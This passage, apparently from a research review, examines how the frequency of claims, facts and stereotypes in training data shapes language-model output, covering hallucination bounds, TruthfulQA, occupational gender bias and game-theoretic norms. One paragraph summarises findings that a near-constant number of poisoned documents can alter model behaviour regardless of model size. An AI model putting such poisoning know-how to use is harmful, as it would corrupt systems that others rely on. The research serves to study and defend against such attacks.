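Showing the table twice made all 13 models favour the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user. Crediting a single table to two users did not overturn their preference for the government. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people making the claim, which is the opposite of what a reader who cared about independent agreement would do.

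This result limits how far the consistency hypothesis can explain what models do with a prompt. In the fine-tuning experiments, models learned from a source's record across many other claims. In this study, one extra copy of a table outweighed whatever the models had learned about government agencies and social media. All 13 models were instruction-tuned, and the researchers did not examine their training data, so the study can't show whether the source ranking comes from pretraining or post-training.

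Instructions reduce the problem but do not solve it. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, but in most cases this did not restore the original ranking. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a reliable source and ignore an unreliable one. On one pairing, the unreliable source influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

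Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79% in a test where a government agency's claim conflicted with a claim that had no source. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government, even though the fine-tuning examples had included only newspapers and named individuals as sources.

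## Rare facts and popular misconceptions

Models also get facts wrong when the prompt contains no conflicting sources. The pretraining corpus may rarely mention a fact, such as a minor poet's birthplace, or may often repeat a falsehood, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Training on more text about the poet should make the model more accurate, but adding text about knuckles could make it less accurate.

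### Facts that few documents mention

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a trivia question depends on the number of pretraining documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both "Dante" and "Florence". BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

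The counts are rough because a document can mention both names without connecting them. The researchers checked 300 matching documents by hand and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about obscure subjects could also simply be harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus, and then trained another without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. The second model had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse overall, but the pattern is still good evidence that the matching documents improve accuracy.

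A model probably needs many exposures to learn a fact at all, so the absolute number of documents stating it matters. Matching the share of documents that give each answer can't explain these results. If all the documents that give a poet's birthplace agree, a model that matched shares would answer correctly whether there were ten documents or 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues did not count false statements, but these are unlikely to be common enough to explain a 75% error rate on obscure facts.

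Larger models learned more from the same text, but progress on rare facts was slow. Extending the trend suggested that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. That estimate comes from one family of old models answering from memory. Giving the GPT-Neo models three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search made them more accurate at every frequency, especially on rare facts.

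### How models store common facts

Frequency also affects how a model represents facts internally. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies about two dozen relations, such as countries and their capitals, in three models whose training data is public (two OLMo models and GPT-J). A model represents each word as a long list of numbers. For some relations, one linear formula converts the numbers for almost any subject into those for the correct answer, so the same formula leads from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo.

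The researchers tested each formula by using it to edit the model's internal numbers and checking whether the answer changed as intended, for example from Miles Davis playing the trumpet to him playing the guitar. In OLMo-7B, the success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the corpus. The success rate averaged more than 90% for relations whose pairs appeared together in the training data at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

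In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether a relation reached this number early or late in training. This also suggests that count matters more than share, because a pair's share of the text stays roughly constant during training while its count rises. However, a model can recall facts without such a formula. When the prompt included worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the formula worked for only 44% and a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

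Merullo and colleagues also used the formulas to estimate how often a term appears in a corpus. They fitted a predictor to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates for the answer terms were within a factor of ten of the true count. With a predictor that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy, 42% were that close. The method is crude, but it could help researchers estimate corpus rates for models with public weights but unpublished training data.

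### Why an accurate predictor invents birthdays

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model can be expected to produce falsehoods even if its corpus contains none. Their result covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no rule can predict. Leaving out some small corrections, it is

rate of false statements ≥ share of statements whose fact appears only once − miscalibration

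Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives about a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source will contain a birthday that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't work out these dates, and 364 of every 365 possible dates are wrong, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements.

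Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With these numbers, their version implies that a perfectly calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 18%, but that the rate need not exceed about 20%. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the training data, though the model does not necessarily get the ones that appear once wrong.

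In this example, the corpus rate of false birthdays is zero and the output rate is about 20%. The model amplifies false birthdays because it correctly predicts that new people will keep appearing.

The bound does not cover facts that appear more than once or facts that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles are mentioned many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models have often invented them anyway, perhaps because they have limited capacity. The theorem also depends on assumptions about facts missing from the corpus. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough, and that Kalai and Vempala avoid this with a further assumption about the probabilities of those missing facts.

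*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the prediction with simple models trained on 10,000 statements about films. These models generate each item in a statement based only on the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less well calibrated, so a false-output rate below 100% is consistent with the bound.

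Miao and Kearns then reduced errors by deliberately miscalibrating models. When they fine-tuned language models on short biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut the rate of false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tested. Repeating examples probably helps by concentrating probability on statements the model has learned well, leaving less for invented ones. The result suggests that removing every duplicate from a corpus, as many developers try to do, may lead models to make more false statements.

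### Familiar wrong answers

The bound predicts how often a model will be wrong, but not which wrong answer it will give. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. The training data was unavailable, so they measured each answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the right ones.

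The bias towards popular answers was strongest for birthplaces. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong city, its answers had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the correct cities. But when it named the wrong director, the median was 5, compared with 21 for the correct directors. A large city is a sensible guess for an unknown birthplace because many people are born there, but no single director accounts for many films.

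A model can also give a common fact in place of a rarer one that was in its training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial prompts that shared most of their words but had different answers. One answer was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The rate at which models gave the common answer to the rarer prompt rose in proportion to the logarithm of this ratio. Larger models made this mistake more often.

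Each complete prompt had only one answer in the training data, so a model that matched frequencies for the whole prompt would always give that answer. The models' answers were closer to how often each answer appeared with just the words the prompts shared. An answer's overall frequency can therefore affect the output even when the prompt contains enough information to determine the correct answer.

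Zhang and colleagues also compared five of OLMo-7B's mistakes with counts from its pretraining corpus, Dolma. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein. The relevant text in Dolma contained 11,365 affirmative statements and 7,265 negative ones. The paper gives no error rates for these mistakes, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how strong it is.

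### Why assistants keep guessing

An assistant could avoid most invented birthdays by admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to decline, but developers also want high benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, a model that is 20% sure of an answer gains an average of 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by declining.

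They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7 on average, and guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. An instruction without a penalty may not be enough. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

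The calculation shows that common scoring rules reward guessing, but not how much of models' guessing they cause, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different rules and compare the results.

### Testing popular misconceptions

The standard test for misconceptions is *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. The questions cover 38 subjects, including health, law and superstition. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tried an initial set on GPT-3, discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

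The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models in each model family were generally less truthful than the smaller ones. For example, when the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

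Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" and irrelevant remarks as true, provided they contained no falsehood. They scored separately whether each answer was informative.

| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
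| 175 billion, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

Larger models produced more falsehoods, but the smallest model's advantage came from uninformative answers. The largest model gave a slightly higher share of answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness nearly tripled the model's share of true answers, also mainly by making its answers less informative.

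Lin and colleagues attribute many of the errors to imitation, reasoning that larger models are better at learning what people write, including their misconceptions. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions was not the main problem. The way the questions were selected doesn't fully explain the trend either, since the average truth score also fell on the 380 questions not tested on GPT-3 in advance, from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest.

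But Lin and colleagues did not count how often any misconception appeared in the training data. Few studies compare a misconception's rate in an open corpus with its rate in model output, although the data for such a study exists. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-J, which was trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Researchers could count the passages in the Pile for and against the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then sample GPT-J's answers many times. The published answers would not be enough, because Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can produce a myth every time even if sampling would produce it only slightly more than half the time.

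### How later models changed the result

In an update, Lin and colleagues reported that the trend reversed in several later models. The largest versions of DeepMind's Gopher, an Anthropic model, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned using human preferences, did better on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark than somewhat smaller ones. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though every prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. This post-training reversed the effect of size in Anthropic's model, since larger versions were less truthful without it. Gopher's developers had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, which may also have helped.

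Models improved gradually at first. *AI Deception* (2023) notes that GPT-4 answered fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that models were less likely than people to accept myths such as the claim that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained. The paper assumes that models encountered both the myths and their refutations online. If so, how widely people believe a myth is a poor predictor of how often a model will repeat it.

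High scores on TruthfulQA can also overstate progress. Many of its questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the correct response, and a model could score well by learning to contradict the question. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses this kind of clue with false answers that also contain negations.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that models learn to distinguish groups of truthful and untruthful authors. A model would infer which group the prompt resembles and continue accordingly. This form of context conditioning could build on the source cues that affect how models treat conflicting claims. If models instead only repeated the most common claim, developers would have to correct each myth separately.

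The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of its answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Training on false answers made its answers less truthful, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. About 160 true answers worked as well as the full set, which suggests that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

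The effect was less convincing on a separate set of misconceptions. Truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error of about ten points, although training on false answers still lowered it to 31%. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from learning to answer "no".

Joshi and colleagues also found that, before Alpaca began to answer, they could predict from its internal activations whether the answer would be true. Their predictions were at most about 70% accurate, while always predicting a false answer would have been about 60% accurate. The predictor may have detected loaded questions rather than an imagined author.

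An experiment with artificial arithmetic gives clearer support. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, so combining 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 or incorrectly give 1, and each equation named its author. In one corpus, some authors were usually right about every symbol and others were usually wrong. A model trained on it predicted that a new author who had been right about three symbols would be right about a fourth. A model trained on a corpus where different authors were right about different symbols did not generalise this way. Models can therefore learn a general notion of a reliable author if the corpus contains consistently reliable ones. Real text is messier, since a model has to infer who is writing and even careful authors disagree.

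If this explanation is right, how often a misconception appears in the corpus matters less than who repeats it and whether the prompt resembles their writing. It would also explain how a small amount of post-training can suppress many myths at once.

### Share and count

Deliberately planted text can also have a large effect when it is a small share of the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that changing a model's behaviour took nearly the same number of planted documents for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on far more ordinary text than the smallest, so planted documents made up about one-twentieth as large a share of its corpus. Developers therefore can't count on a bigger corpus to dilute a harmful pattern.

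Share of the training data may still matter when documents give conflicting answers to the same question. If few other documents conflicted with the planted documents, adding unrelated text would not weaken them, and the model would only need to see them often enough to learn the pattern. Few documents conflict with rare facts either, which would explain why their absolute count matters so much. By contrast, a model has probably seen both a popular misconception and its corrections many times. For misconceptions, the ratio of false to true statements and the kinds of text that contain them should therefore matter more than the number of times the myth appears.

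## Stereotypes about gender, race and disease

A misconception such as the one about cracking knuckles is false, but a stereotype may exaggerate a real difference, reverse it or invent one. Tracing a stereotype to its source therefore requires a real-world rate, such as the share of nurses who are women, as well as the rates in the corpus and the model's output. A model can match its corpus exactly and still misrepresent the world if the corpus does, so a gap between its output and employment statistics doesn't necessarily mean that it amplifies anything in its training data.

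### Diseases and ethnic groups in the Pile

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared all three rates. They searched the Pile for the names of 89 diseases and counted how often words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders appeared within 250 tokens of each name. US health surveys provided consistent figures on how common 15 of the diseases are in most of these groups.

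To measure the models' associations, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients". They filled in every combination of disease and group and averaged the scores each model gave the resulting sentences. They could then rank the groups for each disease according to the corpus, the surveys and the model. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (opposite).

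The table shows which groups ranked first for the 15 diseases, based on the published counts, prevalence figures and rankings. The ethnic rankings cover the five groups with survey data.

| Source | Ethnic group ranked first | Gender ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | White for all 15 | Men for 13, women for 2 |
| Health surveys | Indigenous for 10, Black for 3, white for 1, Hispanic for 1 | Men for 9, women for 6 |
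| Llama 3 70B | Asian for all 15 | Women for all 15 |

Llama 3's output matched neither of the other two sources. Asian Americans had the lowest actual prevalence for 11 of the 15 diseases. But Meta did not train Llama 3 on the Pile alone, so this mismatch is only weak evidence about whether models match the frequencies in their training data.

The Pythia and Mamba models are a better test because their developers trained them only on the Pile. Their rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence at any model size. The rankings usually agreed more with the Pile, especially on gender, but the agreement was weak. Pacific Islanders came last in both the models' rankings and the corpus, but the two seldom agreed on which ethnic group came first. Hispanic people were second to last in the models' rankings for almost all 89 diseases, while Indigenous people held that position in the corpus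 for 86. Larger models followed the corpus less closely on gender, and agreement was no better for diseases that the corpus mentions often.

The models' outputs were closer to the corpus than to the real world, but not close to either. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that differences in the corpus align with the models' scores, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

### Patients and prevalence

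Part of the mismatch arises because the three sources measure different things. The surveys give the chance that a member of a group has a disease, while a corpus count also depends on how large the group is and how often people write about it. In the survey data, 8.6% of white people and 23.5% of Indigenous people have diabetes. In a population with 50 white people for every Indigenous person, white patients would outnumber Indigenous patients by about 18 to 1, so even a corpus of accurate patient records would rank white people first. The ratio in the Pile is about 10 to 1.

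The templates mix the two questions. "Diabetes patients are usually white" can be true in a country where "diabetes is more common in white patients" is false.

Comparing ratios across diseases removes much of the effect of group size, since each group's size is the same for every disease. Even then, mentions in the Pile reflect prevalence poorly. Across the 14 diseases with usable figures for both groups, the ratio of Indigenous to white mentions has a rank correlation of only about −0.2 with the real ratio of prevalence. Some of the counts are also wrong, because the search counted the "white" in "white blood cells" as a mention of race. Chen and colleagues tried software that separates the two uses, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size.

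The models' scores have a similar weakness. Many models ranked one group first for all 89 diseases, and that group changed with the language of the prompt. Llama 3 8B always ranked Asian people first in English and Black people first in French. When the top group is the same for every disease, the ranking probably reflects how much probability the model assigns to the group's name in such a sentence, rather than what it has learned about illness. Subtracting each group's average score across all diseases before ranking would give a better test.

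### Men and women at work

Early research on occupations mostly compared models with employment statistics. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested whom models took an ambiguous pronoun to mean in sentences about people in various occupations. The models' choices were more stereotyped than the US workforce, according to a summary in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026). *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 22 models, most of which overused "she" for jobs held mainly by women and favoured "he" for jobs held mainly by men. It attributes this to training data, but a comparison with the workforce can't show whether a model exaggerates the stereotypes in its corpus or copies a corpus that already exaggerates them.

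Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, also measured the corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted male and female words, such as "he" and "her", in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and women's share was generally lower than in the US workforce.

The researchers then had OLMo-7B, a base model trained on Dolma, continue 23 openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Women's share of the output was on average 8.5 percentage points below their share in the corpus. The average distance from an even split between men and women was 25 points in the corpus and 35 in the output. Occupations with more women in the corpus also tended to have more in the output, and changing the decoding settings made little difference.

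Differences in counting method could produce some of this gap. In the corpus, "the doctor examined her" counts towards women's share of doctors, even if the doctor is a man. Thaler and colleagues discarded any model output that contained both male and female words, which inflates the majority's share. Suppose each text mentions two unrelated people, each with a 30% chance of being a woman. Both are women in 9% of texts and both are men in 49%, so women's share of the remaining texts is 9/58, or about 16%. Most of the model's texts probably followed one person, which would make the distortion smaller.

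### Prompts that don't resemble the training data

A mismatch between prompts and training text can also look like amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, and its public training set of captioned images. For each of 62 occupations, they compared 500 training images whose captions named the occupation with 500 generated images for each of four prompts. They defined amplification as

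amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. Engineers were 25% women in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points, leaving out those where the majority gender switched.

The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, but about 60% of the training captions did. People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job, so captions specified it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers, women made up 40% of the images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the rest. The model's 10% therefore matched the training images whose captions, like its prompt, didn't mention gender, rather than the overall figure of 25%.

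Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were progressively more like the prompts, then used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
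| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because many captions stated the person's gender and the model nearly always followed it. Among captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained in the fourth comparison, mainly for the prompt asking for "a portrait photo", where it was 8.72 points. Still, most of the apparent amplification came from comparing different contexts, and within similar contexts the model came fairly close to frequency matching.

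The same problem may affect the results for OLMo-7B. Its prompts did not indicate the person's gender, whereas many sentences in Dolma presumably follow a name or another clue to it. A fairer comparison would use only passages that introduce a worker without such clues and count the first pronoun that follows.

### Common words and stereotyped words

Some bias tests partly measure how common a word is. StereoSet, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a sentence about a group with one word missing. It then compares the probabilities the model assigns to a stereotypical word and an anti-stereotypical one, such as "strong" and "weak" for men. A model counts as biased if it prefers the stereotypical word in more than half of the sentences.

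*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) compared these preferences with the relative frequency of the two words in Google Books. For RoBERTa, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing text, the correlations were 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. Word frequency could account for about 17%, 13% and 8% of the variation. RoBERTa was not trained on Google Books, and counts from its actual training data might give stronger correlations.

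The researchers also replaced the group in each sentence with another, for example changing "women" to "men". RoBERTa preferred the stereotypical word in 71% of the original gender sentences and 64% of the altered ones. For race, the figures were 61% and 58%. A model that prefers "lazy" to "diligent" for women may well do the same for men, so most of the raw score is not evidence of a stereotype. The scores were consistently higher for the original groups, which suggests some bias, but much less than the benchmark implies.

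How often a stereotype appears in text is also modestly linked to how widely people recognise it. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, asked six Indian annotators whether pairs such as "Bihari" and "labourer" were stereotypes widely held in Indian society. When more annotators recognised a pair, its two terms tended to appear together more often in Indian corpora. This result links the corpora to public opinion rather than model output. The annotators also saw only pairs whose terms occurred together in a collection of 54 million sentences from Indian news and magazines.

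Bhatt and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of training data by comparing multilingual BERT with MuRIL, which has the same architecture but was trained on more Indian text. MuRIL made fewer gendered associations than multilingual BERT with American first names and more with Indian names. The additional Indian text may have led MuRIL to learn more local stereotypes, but other differences in the models' training could also explain the result.

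### How post-training changes the gender balance

Thaler and colleagues also tested two assistants built from OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B SFT had been through instruction tuning, and OLMo-7B Instruct had additional preference training.

| | Women's share compared with the corpus (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 25 |
| Base model | −8.5 | 35 |
| After instruction tuning | +10.5 | 21 |
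| After preference training | +27.1 | 25 |

Preference training raised women's share further. Women were now the majority in most occupations, so the increase moved the output away from an even split again. The increase also varied by occupation. In the Instruct model, women's share was 52 points higher than in the corpus for scientific jobs but only 10 points higher for construction.

Thaler and colleagues suggest that the post-training data caused the shift. Male words made up 61% of the gendered words near occupations in the instruction-tuning data, a more even balance than in Dolma. In the preference data, the preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones. But neither dataset favoured women, so frequency matching can't explain why the final model favoured them. The prompts also differed, with the base model continuing a sentence and the assistants answering requests such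 as "Describe a specific person who is a [occupation]".

Gadhia and colleagues tested a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, at four stages of training. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the workers' gender, then used another model to identify it. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the base model wrote about a woman half the time, the final version would do so about 76% of the time.

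Counts in the instruction-tuning data don't explain this rise either. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The first increase may be partly due to a change of prompt, since the base model received the opening of a story and the later versions received an instruction. The odds still rose another 36% across the later versions, which shared a prompt, although the margins of error overlap.

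Post-training raised the share of female characters overall, but the order of the occupations stayed stereotyped. The odds of a female character were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters as for artists.

Unlike OLMo-7B, the OLMo 3 base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered. The researchers did not measure OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so the reason is unknown. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) also reports that language models overrepresent female characters across occupations in the stories they write.

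### Prejudice that direct questions miss

A model can treat groups differently even when the gender balance of its characters looks fair. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender in the prompt, post-training made the content of stories about men considerably more varied. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after instruction tuning, and after the later stages they were not clearly more varied than the base model's.

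In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found a sharper contrast between how models describe African Americans and how they judge speakers of African American English. They gave models matched texts in that dialect and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the speakers were like. When asked explicitly about African Americans, the models often described them favourably. But they associated the dialect with negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and recommended harsher verdicts for its speakers in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback reduced the overt prejudice but not the covert prejudice against the dialect's speakers.

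Context conditioning is a plausible explanation. Training examples that discourage insults about a named group may not affect prompts in which only the dialect indicates that group. Testing this would require counting how often the post-training data contains African American English. The models tested were GPT-4 and older models, so the results may not hold for current assistants. Gadhia and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 that also suggest post-training changes how bias appears without removing the underlying associations.

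Post-training did not make the disease rankings in *Cross-Care* accurate either. In English, Mistral-7B ranked white people first for 38 of the 89 diseases, and an instruction-tuned version did so for 87, but the correlation with real prevalence only moved from −0.20 to −0.13. In Chinese, the base version of Llama 2 70B ranked men first for 88 diseases, and the chat version ranked non-binary people first for 88. A change that affects nearly every disease in the same way more likely comes from a general preference for certain words than from medical knowledge.

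### Rebalancing the corpus

In 2023, Pythia's developers repeated the last 7% of pretraining for several models after changing masculine pronouns in the data to feminine ones. The retrained models made fewer stereotyped choices on a test of pronouns and occupations. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, this is good evidence that the frequency of pronouns affects gender stereotypes. But the developers replaced pronouns in only one direction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a balanced corpus would have.

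Choosing more specialised text has been less successful. Chen and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that had been further pretrained on medical writing, and the models' disease rankings still did not match real prevalence. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduces a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and compares models trained on it with models trained on general web text. In a test of opioid prescribing, all the models were sensitive to patients' demographic details, but in different ways. Those trained on the healthcare corpus prescribed too much for some ethnic groups, including American Indians and Alaska Natives, and too little for elderly patients. Neither study altered the frequency of one association while keeping the rest of the data fixed, so they provide little evidence on whether deliberate rebalancing would work.

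The image experiment by Seshadri and colleagues suggests why a model trained on an apparently balanced corpus could still reproduce a stereotype. In a hypothetical dataset of 100 pictures of engineers, 50 have captions that mention gender, and 20 of those show women. Only five of the other 50 do. Adding 50 pictures captioned "female engineer" would make women half of the total. But women would still make up only 10% of the pictures captioned simply "engineer", so a model that matched frequencies in context would still draw a man nine times out of ten when the prompt didn't specify gender. To change this, developers would need to add pictures of women with captions that don't mention gender, or remove the word "female" from existing captions.

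## Lying, cheating and other departures from social norms

Writing about honesty is probably as selective as captions, which tend to mention an engineer's gender when it is unusual for the job. Newspapers report frauds and advice columns tell readers how to behave, but few people write down the small lies they tell in a week. The share of text that shows people lying may therefore differ greatly from the share of people who lie. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms (what people usually do) from prescriptive norms (what people approve of). A corpus contains evidence of both, and post-training adds examples and ratings that favour approved behaviour.

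The main studies compare models' output with people's choices, numbers in the prompt or survey results. They don't count lies or broken rules in a corpus, so they can show which kind of norm the output resembles, but any link to pretraining frequency is an inference.

### Predicting people's choices in games

Strategic games give people reasons to bluff, retaliate and exploit trust. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether base or post-trained models better predict what people do in these games. The test used 10,050 human decisions and 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer.

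| Game | What the person decided | Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may lie about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | Whether to cooperate, or which option to choose | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
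| All games | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

For each decision, the researchers gave each model the rules and the dialogue so far, then recorded the probability it gave each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject". The model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices won the comparison. The researchers dropped comparisons in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or neither reached a correlation of 0.3. That left 235 of 480 comparisons, but base models also won most comparisons at every other cutoff the researchers tried.

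The gap persisted when the prompt format changed. Post-trained models learn from conversations with special markers around each turn, while base models learn mostly from plain text. In the main comparison, each model received its usual format. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the conversation format, which the base models had not been trained on. Rewording the prompt also made little difference. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation tasks, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons, including 105 of 108 when the prompt asked what a human would do and 100 of 106 when it described a selfish player. These two wordings should have narrowed the gap if post-trained models had merely defaulted to polite behaviour.

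These results concern models' predictions of people, not the models' own behavior. A model could predict that buyers will distrust a seller and still tell the truth when it plays the seller. The people in the persuasion game were all buyers, so the data doesn't record how often people lied. A model's honesty may depend on other influences, including stories about AI in its training data.

Correlation also can't show that a model's predicted frequencies match the real ones. Suppose people cooperate 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three situations, and a model predicts 50%, 70% and 90%. The correlation is perfect, but the model overestimates cooperation by 30 percentage points each time.

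### Why the result reverses in simpler games

Post-trained models did better than base models when there was no history of earlier rounds. They won 57 comparisons to 14 on 2,416 games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32, but from the second round onwards base models won 82 to 4.

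This result rules out the simplest explanation, that post-training makes models worse at predicting people in general. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people should act, which helps only where people do act that way. They compared people's choices and models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, post-trained models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and base models' predictions at 0.28.

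But an equilibrium describes self-interested play, which people don't necessarily approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, the equilibrium is for both to betray. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 on games of this type too. Closeness to equilibrium therefore suggests a shift towards textbook game theory more than towards honesty or fairness.

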